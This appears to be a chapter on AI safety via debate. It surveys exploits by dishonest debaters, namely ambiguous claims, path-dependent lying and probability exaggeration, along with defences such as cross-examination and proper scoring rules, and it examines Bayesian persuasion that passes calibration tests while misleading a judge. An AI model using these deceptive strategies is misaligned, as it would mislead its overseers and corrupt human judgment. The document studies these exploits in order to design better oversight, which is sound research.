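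### Judging one step without the rest

Recursion also assumes that a judge can evaluate a small piece of an argument mostly on its own. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide reasoning among many people, tested this assumption in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020).

An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false (the expert put its probability at 90% or more, or at 10% or less). The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked quotations to rebut each step. The judges had not read the review, and each judgment covered a single step. Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. Others estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming all the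 subclaims were true.

At least four judges evaluated each step. The researchers took a chosen percentile of their estimates as the score for that step, and accepted the main claim only if every step scored above a threshold. A single implausible step was therefore enough to sink a claim. For each format, they looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while more than 80% of the accepted claims were true:

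| What the judges could see | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a case with subclaims and quotations | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The arguments helped only a little, since rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. The researchers also chose these settings after seeing the data, which inflates the results. When they used the median judge and a threshold of 75% for the full cases, accuracy fell to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they rated most false claims as more likely true than false.

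Nine false claims passed when Ought used a setting that accepted a step if its 25th percentile was above 50%. In eight of them, the judges overlooked that key evidence was missing, and eight also contained steps too complex to judge reliably. Three relied on ambiguous or figurative quotations. Three of the nine may not have been clearly false to begin with.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic view of history was spreading. Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats." The reviewer was using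 these words to insult immature adults. The evidence that they were adults, such as one being a college graduate, was scattered across the review, but the rebuttal could quote only 200 characters.

The judges of the first claim had to say whether the subclaims supported the conclusion, which is in effect the standing question, and they still missed the gap. The second expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations in rebuttals, and there was no quotation to show that evidence was missing. Ought proposed letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals, which debate already allows. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unaided judges than about debate. It was also narrow in scope, since Ought's staff wrote the claims and the cases and knew what the experiment was for. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced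 the results on a forum. The researcher Wei Dai later commented there that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and, having found nothing more recent, asked whether this was Ought's final update.

### Arguing about what counts as true

Debaters can also exploit the word "true." The standard example from philosophy is "The king of France is bald." France has no king, so the sentence doesn't seem true, but calling it false suggests that France has a king with hair. A debater who is losing on the facts can shift the argument to whether sentences like this one count as true or false.

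Barnes and Christiano switched from asking whether claims were true to having the judge decide, for each question in a round, which of two competing answers was better. "France has no king" is clearly a better answer to a yes-or-no question about the French king's hair than either yes or no. The change also helps an honest debater who is uncertain, because "probably this, but possibly that" can beat a confident answer if the debater can show that the confidence is unjustified. If the original question was unclear, debaters could ask a *question-definer* what it meant. The question-definer knew about as much physics as the judge and saw neither the debate nor the official answer.

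But which answer is better depends on why someone asked. Filan, who grew up in Australia and lives in the United States, suggested the question "Is Daniel an Australian?" The correct answer is yes, which misleads anyone who wants to know where he lives. Once usefulness counts, a debater can also appeal to the consequences of the verdict. Barnes recalled a team in American policy debate, a competitive school and university format, arguing that a decision in its favour would make debating more fun and so benefit students. She thought designers could try to ban such appeals but should not want to, since questions about what a person ought to do can't always be answered without them. The new standard therefore removes a verbal trick but leaves the judge more open to moral pressure.

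### A claim with two meanings

The most stubborn exploit was ambiguity. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to establish *Y* and argues as follows:

1. *X* is true.
2. If *X* is true, then *Y* is true.

*X* can mean either *X*₁, which is true but doesn't imply *Y*, or *X*₂, which implies *Y* but is false. If the honest debater disputes *X*, the dishonest one says it meant *X*₁. If the honest debater disputes that *X* implies *Y*, the dishonest one says it meant *X*₂. Each defence is sound on its own, and the judge in a recursive debate concentrates on one of them. This is the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

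The team encountered it in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Here *X* is "the iceberg's displacement increases" and *Y* is "the water spills over."

Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms. It floats when it pushes aside 900 kilograms of water, or 900 litres. At first, 700 of those litres are ice and 200 are the air bubble. When the air escapes and water fills the hollow, the ice sinks until 900 litres of ice are under water. "The iceberg's displacement" could now mean either of two things:

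- The volume of ice below the waterline (*X*₁). This rises from 700 to 900 litres, but the extra ice only takes the place of the air, so nothing spills.
- The volume of ice and air together below the waterline (*X*₂). An increase in this volume would raise the water, but it stays at 900 litres.

The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but this was hard to do in 250 characters and did not work reliably in practice. The phrase also had other readings, since an iceberg displaces air as well as water. The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters will inevitably say ambiguous things too. Recursion makes the problem worse by separating a claim from the context that would have shown what it meant.

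### How cross-examination works

Asking the opponent what it meant doesn't help if the opponent already knows which step is under attack. Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but nobody can foresee all the questions in a large debate. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who knew of a similar mechanism from complexity theory and suggested questioning a version of the debater that didn't yet know which step was under attack.

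When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters, outside the judge's view. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the interpretation of the statement that suits the current dispute. The opponent can repeat the question about ten times, each time to a fresh copy, and quote an answer to the judge.

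In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. There are three possibilities:

- If the copies usually say the ice alone, the honest debater disputes the second step. More ice under water doesn't make the tub overflow if the total volume under water stays the same.
- If they usually say the ice and the air, it disputes the first step. The air leaves instead of sinking with the ice, so the total does not increase.
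- If they refuse to answer or reject both options, it rephrases the question and, if that fails, shows the judge the refusals. A debater who won't say what a claim means should not be able to rely on it.

Answering at random doesn't help the dishonest debater. If each copy chooses between the two readings with equal probability, ten questions produce a contradiction 99.8% of the time. If each copy has a 90% chance of giving the same reading, a contradiction appears only 65% of the time, but the honest debater then knows the usual answer and can attack the step that is false under that reading.

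A simpler debate in the team's rules shows the same thing. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. It could say that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10." If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the addition works, but there is only one prime in the second range. Under cross-examination, the dishonest debater chose the second reading, and the honest debater directly challenged the false count.

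Cross-examination matters most when a concept is too large to spell out. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a million-step computation whose memory at each step is far too big to write down. The honest debater wants to halve the computation repeatedly, which would isolate a single step in about 20 rounds. But a short description of the memory at the halfway point fits many different states, some compatible with the first half and others with the second. By questioning copies of the opponent about single bits of the memory, the honest debater can proceed as if the opponent had written out every state at the start. In theory, this lets a judge settle a larger class of problems than ordinary debate does.

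Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the exploit as *path-dependent lying*, because the dishonest debater calls a statement true on one path through the argument and false on another. It lists cross-examination as an approach to the problem, but notes that cross-examination does not help when neither debater can locate the false step.

### What cross-examination leaves open

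The method depends on whether the honest debater can predict how the copies will answer, so that it can choose the right step to attack. Barnes and colleagues assumed that each debater knows everything the other knows, because both are copies of one model. A commenter objected that the two copies might each spend their effort on their own side of the argument. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations during the debate, though it remained uncertain how well this would work.

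Shared knowledge also creates a difficulty for a dishonest debater, which wants to surprise its opponent while agreeing with its own copies, even though all of them are the same model. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and partners lose if they choose different moves. A team that always plays rock will lose, because the other team can predict it and play paper, but partners who choose at random match only one time in three. The researchers thought that such a game has no equilibrium, so training might behave strangely or never settle. An honest debater avoids this problem by saying what it meant, but a model may train for a long time before it becomes honest.

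A debater can also still force a draw by wasting time and causing confusion, and the extra questions may give it new ways to do so. A questioner can make an honest opponent look inconsistent by choosing which of ten answers to quote. If honest copies each misread a difficult question one time in twenty, at least one of the ten will give a stray answer 40% of the time. Letting the judge see all ten answers would weaken this trick, but would take more of the judge's attention.

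The method is hard to test with people because nobody can save a copy of a person, so the OpenAI team devised two substitutes. In the first, if an answer surprises the questioner, the debate returns to the original statement, the opponent commits to an answer, and the debate resumes. A debater who is about to lose could demand this repeatedly, so it works only if both debaters act in good faith.

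The second version uses teams of two. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the dispute. Bob's partner, who has seen the debate only up to the original statement, answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins, because Bob's answer must have stood out.

The team had not tested this version when it published the rules, and commenters soon found a way to exploit it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a debater with a 20% chance of winning should issue a challenge even when the opponent has done nothing wrong. One commenter suggested asking yes-or-no questions and awarding the win only if Bob and his partner disagree. But Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest people would answer differently, and Bob's team could protect itself by always saying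 yes. Another commenter proposed reversing the question at random for one of the partners, so that two yeses would count as a disagreement, though this restricts Alice to questions that can be reversed without anyone noticing.

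## What goes wrong when the experts state probabilities?

Cross-examination makes a debater commit to what a claim means, but an honest debater can know what a claim means and still be unsure whether it is true. The uncertainty may be empirical, such as whether a sensor gave a good reading last week, or logical, such as whether a 300-digit number is prime. The number either is prime or isn't, but a debater who has run only a few quick tests can say at best that it probably is. If the protocol accepts only yes or no, this debater must either overstate its case or give up a claim that is probably right. Barnes and Christiano therefore wanted debaters to be able to state probabilities.

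The judges rewarded exaggeration because they decided each round by asking which answer was better. Suppose the honest figure for a claim is 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim turns out true 98% of the time, and in those cases 99.99% looks like the better answer. The judge therefore prefers the dishonest debater 98% of the time, and debaters trained to maximise their chance of winning will learn to exaggerate. The other debater's best reply is to say 99.999%, which the first can then beat with a still higher figure. Both end up claiming certainty, and the judge never learns that there was a 2% chance of error.

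Grading a single expert's answers as right or wrong has a similar effect. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday scores nothing for admitting it, but has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point if it names a random date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models work this way, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

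In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's stated confidence changes when training gives it one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, and for some questions they removed the paragraphs that held the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average, so it claimed near-certainty almost every time. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy barely changed, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 40 points to 46.

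### Paying for accuracy

Barnes and Christiano's remedy was a *proper scoring rule*, a payment for probability statements that is highest in expectation when the speaker states its real belief. They used the logarithmic score. A debater who gives a claim probability *q* receives ln *q* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *q*) if it is false. These payments are never positive, so the best possible score is zero. If the debater really believes the claim with probability *p*, it expects to receive

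*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this expression as *q* changes is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it. The debater therefore does best by saying *q* = *p*.

Each debater's reward is its own score minus the opponent's. When the claim in the example is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 nats, the unit of the logarithmic score when the logarithms are natural. When the claim is false, the honest debater had given that outcome a probability of 2% and the dishonest one had given it 0.01%, so the dishonest debater loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 nats. The honest debater's average lead is

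0.02 × 5.298 − 0.98 × 0.020 ≈ 0.086 nats

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. It is zero if the two debaters state the same probability and positive otherwise, so no exaggeration, however slight, benefits a debater on average.

Subtracting the opponent's score keeps the debate zero-sum. It doesn't change which probability a debater should state, because a debater can't affect the opponent's score by changing its own stated probability. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) had used the same method for any number of forecasters, giving each one its own score minus the average of the others' scores.

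The scoring rewards honesty on average, but the results are noisy. The honest debater's lead on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.74 nats, almost nine times its average. It takes about 300 questions for the average lead to reach two standard errors above zero. In a run of 100 questions, there is a 13% chance that every claim turns out true, in which case the dishonest debater comes out ahead on every question.

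The logarithmic score also has no lower limit. A debater who claims certainty and is wrong loses infinitely many points, so in practice designers have to cap either the probabilities or the penalty. Damani and colleagues point out another problem when an expert chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Suppose the expert earns one point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score for its confidence. If its best answer has a 50% chance of being right and it states 50% confidence, its expected score is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It can get zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The expert therefore expects a higher score from a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

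The *quadratic score*, also known as the Brier score, instead subtracts (*q* − *x*)² from the reward for correctness, where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is at most one point. An expert who honestly reports its chance *p* of being right expects *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Training with this reward cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3, while accuracy stayed almost the same, at 62%. On the other sets of questions the gap was 21 percentage points, which is still large but less than half the gap with the simpler reward. Two debaters who each state a probability for the same claim have no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because a claim that is easy to be sure about is just as easy for the opponent.

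This is good evidence that a scoring rule can teach a model to report its uncertainty when the trainers have an answer key. Models without such training do this poorly, at least in debates. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each speech, the models privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win a debate, so well-calibrated figures would average 50%. Their average started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3% by the last speech, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides finished at 75% or more. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their odds were even, they started at 50% but still rose to 57%.

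These figures concern winning rather than the truth of particular claims, and the models gained nothing by being accurate. Still, they suggest that a debater can exaggerate without planning to deceive, and that arguing for a position makes the exaggeration worse. Even a calibrated expert can mislead a judge by choosing which probabilities to report.

### When only the winner gets a prize

A scoring rule works as intended only if the expert wants a high score. An expert who wants to outscore somebody else may be willing to lower its average score to do so. Barnes and Christiano therefore specified that debaters should train to maximise their expected score, not their probability of winning.

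The difference has caused trouble in forecasting contests, which usually give the prize to whoever has the highest total score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report what they believe, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 91% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. The prize therefore restores the incentive to exaggerate that the proper scoring rule had removed.

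Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and their rank, and found that such forecasters typically push the probabilities they state toward 0 or 1. A reader who takes these probabilities at face value will think the forecasters are overconfident, even if their private beliefs are perfectly calibrated. Correcting for the exaggeration requires a good model of how much each forecaster wants to win.

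Contestants in real forecasting competitions sometimes choose their forecasts to improve their chance of winning a prize. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize." Witkowski and colleagues note that when forecasters do this, the organiser gets less accurate forecasts, and the forecasters put effort into predicting each other that they could have put into predicting the games.

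Contest organisers have often assumed that asking enough questions solves the problem. Adding up scores does help against the dishonest debater who says 99.99%. That debater loses as much on one false claim as it gains on about 263 true ones, so in a contest of up to 264 questions the honest debater has the higher total as soon as any claim turns out false. The chance of at least one false claim is above 50% after 35 questions and 87% after 100.

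But honesty isn't always the best strategy, even though it beats one clumsy liar. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster can have a reason to misreport no matter how many questions there are. Weak forecasters exaggerate because riskier forecasts give them a better chance of a lucky win. Forecasters who are far ahead move their forecasts toward everyone else's to protect their lead.

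Suppose one forecaster knows that each of many independent events has a 90% chance of happening, and the others know nothing and say 50%. Under the quadratic score, if the informed forecaster says 90%, it gains 0.24 on its rivals with each event that happens and loses 0.56 with each one that doesn't, so it wins only if more than 70% of the events happen. If it says 70%, it gains 0.16 and loses 0.24, and the threshold falls to 60%. With 32 events, its chance of failing to win falls from about 0.08% to almost nothing. This improvement is tiny because the forecaster was already nearly certain to win, but anyone relying on its forecasts is now told 70% when the true probability is 90%.

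With only one event, both informed and uninformed forecasters exaggerate. If one forecaster knows that the event has a 10% chance of happening and its only rival knows nothing, then in equilibrium the informed one says 0% and the other says 0% or 100% at random. The informed forecaster wins 70% of the time. The judge would see two experts who both claim to be certain, even though one has no information.

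Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly truthful if each thinks it has a real chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other's figures and about how the events will turn out. The researchers expect these conditions to hold in many practical contests with a moderate number of questions. AI debaters may not meet them, because two copies of one model, though evenly matched, can each predict fairly well what the other will say.

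### Giving the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues looked for a contest that has a single winner but still rewards honesty. They first proved that any such contest must involve chance. A rule without chance only determines which forecaster wins under each possible outcome, and there are finitely many ways to do this. A forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so some of them must have the same effect on who wins. The forecaster therefore can't always strictly prefer to state the true one.

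They therefore gave the prize by lottery, with odds that depend on the scores. For one claim and two debaters, each debater wins with probability

½ + ½ × (own score − opponent's score)

where the scores come from a proper scoring rule that always pays between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (*q* − *x*)². The two probabilities add up to 1. Each debater's chance of winning now rises in proportion to its own score, so whoever wants to win also wants a high expected score, and should be honest whatever it thinks the other will say.

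In the example with 98% and 99.99%, the honest debater has a 49.98% chance of winning if the claim is true and a 51.97% chance if it is false, which gives 50.02% overall. Honesty is the best strategy, but a debater who lies in this way loses only about one extra contest in 5,000. For two forecasters and a single event, Witkowski and colleagues proved that no truthful contest can do better if it treats the forecasters alike, varies smoothly with their figures and always favours the more accurate one. They also proved that, under similar conditions, no truthful contest can rank forecasters by the logarithmic score, because that score is unbounded.

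For many independent claims, they proposed holding a separate lottery for each claim and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of claims grows, the more accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but in this example that takes a very large number of claims. The table compares four ways of rewarding the two debaters. Its last column gives the number of questions needed before the honest debater's average lead, or the amount by which its share of wins exceeds one half, is two standard errors above zero.

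| Reward | Honest debater's result if the claim is true | If it is false | Average | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win for the better answer | loses | wins | wins 2% | never |
| Difference in logarithmic scores | −0.020 | +5.298 | +0.086 | about 300 |
| Difference in quadratic scores | −0.0004 | +0.0394 | +0.0004 | about 800 |
| Lottery based on quadratic scores | wins 49.98% | wins 51.97% | wins 50.02% | about 25 million |

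The lottery is much more useful against larger lies. If the honest figure is 60% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the honest debater wins 58% of the lotteries, and about 150 lotteries are enough to show the difference. The quadratic score hardly separates 98% from 99.99%. That may be acceptable when rare failures don't matter, but it makes the score a poor fit for safety questions, where a 2% chance of disaster and a 0.01% chance call for different decisions.

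Most of the remaining noise comes from the draw itself. A contest with one indivisible prize can't avoid this, but people who train AI systems can give fractional rewards, so they can reward each debater with the difference in scores. The main lesson they can then take from the contest research is to avoid turning those scores back into a win or a loss, for example by keeping whichever model wins more debates.

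### Claims that depend on each other

Probabilities create another difficulty when a debater makes several related claims. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that *A* and *B* are both true and together refute the honest answer. The honest debater has good independent grounds for its answer, so it knows that *A* and *B* can't both be true. But it can't tell which one is false, so it gives each a 50% probability of being true.

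These two figures are correct, but they leave out the most important thing the honest debater knows, which is that at least one of the claims is false. A judge who treats the claims as independent will multiply the figures and conclude that the dishonest argument has a 25% chance of being sound, when its real chance is zero. Longer arguments make the mistake worse. If exactly one of twenty claims is false and the honest debater doesn't know which, it has to give each claim a 95% chance of being true, and multiplying these gives the whole argument a 36% chance of being sound.

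Under Barnes and Christiano's solution, when one debater asks and answers a series of questions, both debaters assume that debater's earlier answers are correct when they state probabilities for each new question. The honest debater then says that *A* is 50% likely, and that *B* is 0% likely if *A* is true, so the product is correctly zero. With twenty claims, its probabilities would be 19/20 for the first, 18/19 for the second, and so on, down to 1/2 for the nineteenth and 0 for the last.

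This also gives the honest debater a specific claim to dispute. Before, the debaters disagreed moderately about *A* and about *B*, and the honest debater had no particular reason to dispute either one. Now they disagree completely about whether *B* is true if *A* is, and the honest debater can use its independent grounds to argue that it isn't. The logarithmic score suits this arrangement because the scores for *A* and for *B* given *A* add up to the score for the probability of both. Some newer protocols rely more heavily on probabilities and have one side estimate how likely each of the other's claims is to be true.

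However, an expert's stated probability of *B* given *A* can be hard to check. If *A* turns out to be false, no observation shows whether *B* would have been true had *A* been true. A bookmaker would then cancel the bet, but a judge has to reason about the hypothetical case.

### The verdict settles the score

Weather forecasts can be scored against the actual weather, and Damani and colleagues had official answers to score against. A debate about a question that nobody can check has no such reference, so the judge's final verdict has to decide which probability was closer. This demands a lot of the judge. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of honest arguments about their physics problems, the largest disagreement over any of the final, smallest claims was between nearly 100% and 96%. Suppose the honest debater says 99.99% and the dishonest one says 96%. Under the logarithmic score,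 the honest debater scores higher on average only if the judge accepts the claim more than 99.3% of the time. Barnes and Christiano put the requirement at 99% or more in many cases, and thought it probably unreasonable to expect such confidence from a judge.

A debater who wants a high score should therefore state the probability that the judge will accept the claim. If the judge errs at random, this stays close to the probability that the claim is true. For example, if the judge has a 3% chance of error either way, a claim that is 98% likely to be true has a 95.1% chance of being accepted, so the debater scores best by stating 95.1%. Stating 99.99% still scores worse than stating 98%, so the rule still discourages exaggeration.

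Judges' errors do more damage when the debater can foresee them. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true but sounds absurd to a layperson, and judges accept it in only one debate out of ten. Stating 10% then earns the highest expected score, so a debater trained on these scores will learn to say 10%. It will look perfectly calibrated to anyone who checks its statements against past verdicts. Unlike a weather forecaster, the debater can also change the outcome it is predicting. If it finds an argument that makes judges reject the claim every time, it can say 0% and get the highest score the rule allows.

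## Can an expert mislead while every stated probability is calibrated?

Suppose the judge never errs when scoring the debaters, so they do best by stating what they believe. A proper scoring rule then rewards a debater for knowing how flawed its claims are, but the claims can still be flawed. A dishonest expert can say "there is a 10% chance that this point misleads," be right about the odds, and still win with a misleading answer.

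### Admitting a flaw at the right odds

Under the logarithmic score, a lone expert loses points for being unsure, even when it states its doubt honestly. For example, an expert that honestly reports a 10% risk loses 0.33 nats on average.

In a debate, this penalty cancels out because the opponent faces the same uncertainty. If the opponent agrees with the 10%, the two scores are equal. If it says 30% to make the flaw look worse, it scores 0.12 nats lower than the expert on average. The opponent has nothing to correct, and the expert has already made the criticism the opponent would have made. A judge who accepts every point that is more likely sound than misleading will accept this one.

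This move follows from the scoring rule, but Barnes and Christiano do not list it among the exploits they found, and their team did not report that any debater had used it. Nobody raises it in the comments on their rules or on the earlier report by Barnes and colleagues. When Barnes advertised for volunteers to play the dishonest side, she asked for people who believed that some dishonest strategy should win, but she did not describe this one.

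The problem becomes serious when an answer has many parts. Suppose an answer makes ten points, each with an independent 10% chance of misleading, and the expert accurately reports each risk. A judge who accepts any point with at least a 50% chance of being sound will accept all ten. But the chance that all ten are sound is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the judge has accepted an answer that probably misleads somewhere. The chance that the whole answer is sound falls below 50% at seven points if each has a 10% risk, at 14 points if each has a 5% risk, and at 69 points if each has a 1% risk.

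The ten figures don't determine how likely the whole answer is to be sound. If all ten points rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the whole answer is sound 90% of the time. If exactly one of the ten points is misleading and the expert doesn't know which, the expert will still give each point a 10% chance of being misleading, but the whole answer is never sound. Barnes and Christiano's rule for dependent claims exposes the second case, but it doesn't help when the ten points are independent, because each still has a 90% chance of being sound whatever the judge assumes about the others.

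### The prosecutor's investigation

Applying the threshold to the answer as a whole rules out the ten-point answer, but an expert who knows the threshold can stop at six points. The chance that all six are sound is 53%, so the judge accepts an answer that has a 47% chance of misleading. The judge's belief is correct, but the expert has chosen the answer's length so that it just passes the threshold.

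Economists study this as *Bayesian persuasion*. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three ways of influencing what people do: changing their incentives, making an outcome easier to achieve, and changing what they know. Bayesian persuasion is the third. The person being persuaded understands how the information was produced and draws the right conclusions from it.

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the standard example in 2011. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor doesn't know who is guilty but chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the result truthfully.

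With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows these rates, calculates that an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
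|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent, even though the judge's beliefs are calibrated at every step. As the last column shows, the judge is right no more often than with no investigation, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the evidence.

No investigation can do better for the prosecutor. If the judge convicts a fraction *c* of defendants, and at least half of those are guilty, then *c*/2 can't exceed the 30% who are guilty in total. More generally, if a fraction *p* of defendants are guilty and the judge requires a probability *t* that is higher than *p*, the prosecutor can get convictions at a rate of

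*p* / *t*

A stricter judge limits the damage but doesn't end it. If the judge required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could still get 33 convictions per 100 defendants, three more than a perfect investigation would produce. The economist Robertson modelled a judge who weighs the loss from a wrongful conviction more heavily than the gain from a just verdict. The prosecutor benefited even when this loss aversion was extreme, as long as the prosecutor didn't underestimate it.

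That condition matters because the prosecutor's best investigation leaves no margin for error. If the prosecutor plans for a judge who requires 50% and the judge requires 51%, nobody gets convicted. A mistake about the share of guilty defendants has the same effect. If 29% of defendants are guilty instead of 30%, an incriminated defendant is only 48.8% likely to be guilty, and the judge acquits. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a prosecutor who lacks this knowledge. A judge can gain some protection by being hard to predict, since a cautious prosecutor will aim above the threshold. Aiming for 60% would reduce the convictions from 60 to 50. However, a model that trains for a long time against one judge has plenty of opportunity to learn the threshold.

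The economist Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, connected the model to worries about persuasive AI. The discussion includes the objection that in most real cases nobody could list all the possible states of the world. This makes the best investigation hard to calculate, but an expert can benefit from a selective one without finding the best. For example, an expert who has to show that a program is safe can choose tests that safe programs always pass and many unsafe ones pass too.

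A more serious limit is that the prosecutor must be unable to hide or alter a result. *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025), a set of lecture slides on financial reporting, contrasts this with ordinary disclosure, in which a manager sees the evidence first and then decides what to reveal. Without a commitment to report results fully and accurately, a prosecutor would report that everyone looked guilty, and the judge would ignore the reports. An AI expert usually makes no binding commitment about how it will gather evidence, but a judge who checks the expert's record can unintentionally create one.

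### Passing a calibration test

The natural check on a forecaster is to see whether events it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, studied what an expert can gain while passing such a test. In their model, the expert gives a forecast every day, the decision-maker acts on it, and both then see what happened. For a yes-or-no event, the expert passes after *T* days if

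Σ (*N*_f / *T*) × |*r*_f − *f*| ≤ ε

Here *N*_f is the number of days on which the expert gave the forecast *f*, *r*_f is the share of those days on which the event happened, and ε is the permitted error, which shrinks as the record grows. While the expert passes the test, the decision-maker accepts the forecasts as stated. If the expert fails, it receives a penalty.

Jain and Perchet illustrate the test with ten days of weather in a place where each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A coarse forecaster knows the same facts but gives vaguer forecasts of 60% or 40%. An extreme forecaster says 100% or 0%. The last column below adds the average penalty each would get under the quadratic score.

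| Forecaster | Rain when it gave the higher figure | Rain when it gave the lower figure | Calibration test | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful (80% or 20%) | 4 days of 5 | 1 day of 5 | passes | 0.16 |
| Coarse (60% or 40%) | 3 days of 5 | 2 days of 5 | passes | 0.24 |
| Extreme (100% or 0%) | 4 days of 5 | 1 day of 5 | fails | 0.20 |

The coarse forecaster passes and the extreme forecaster fails, even though the extreme forecaster's forecasts are better. Someone who said 50% every day would also pass, since it rained on five of the ten days.

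Jain and Perchet proved that this is the general pattern when the process behind the events is stable over time. An expert who passes the calibration test in the long run can give one forecast for situations with different true probabilities, as long as that forecast is their correct average, but it cannot make its forecasts more extreme than the true probabilities. If the penalty for failing is high enough, the most that an expert who knows the true probabilities can earn equals what it could earn in a Bayesian persuasion problem.

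An expert who knows exactly who is guilty can face the same problem as the prosecutor. It says "50%" about all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and "0%" about the other 40. The judge would have no reason to trust these figures without a calibration test, but the test lets the judge confirm afterwards that half of the defendants given 50% were guilty. The test therefore replaces the commitment that the prosecutor needed, and the expert gets its 60 convictions.

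Their application is a financial platform that predicts whether the market will be in a high or a low state. The true probability of a high state is always either 5% or 95%. The platform wants a reputation for precision, but it also wants users to stay on the site, which they do for longer when a forecast leaves them unsure. For some weightings of these two aims, it does best by announcing 15% or 85%. When the true probability is 5%, it announces 15% eight times out of nine and 85% the other time, and it does the reverse when the true probability is 95%. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though some users are told 85% when the true probability is 5%.

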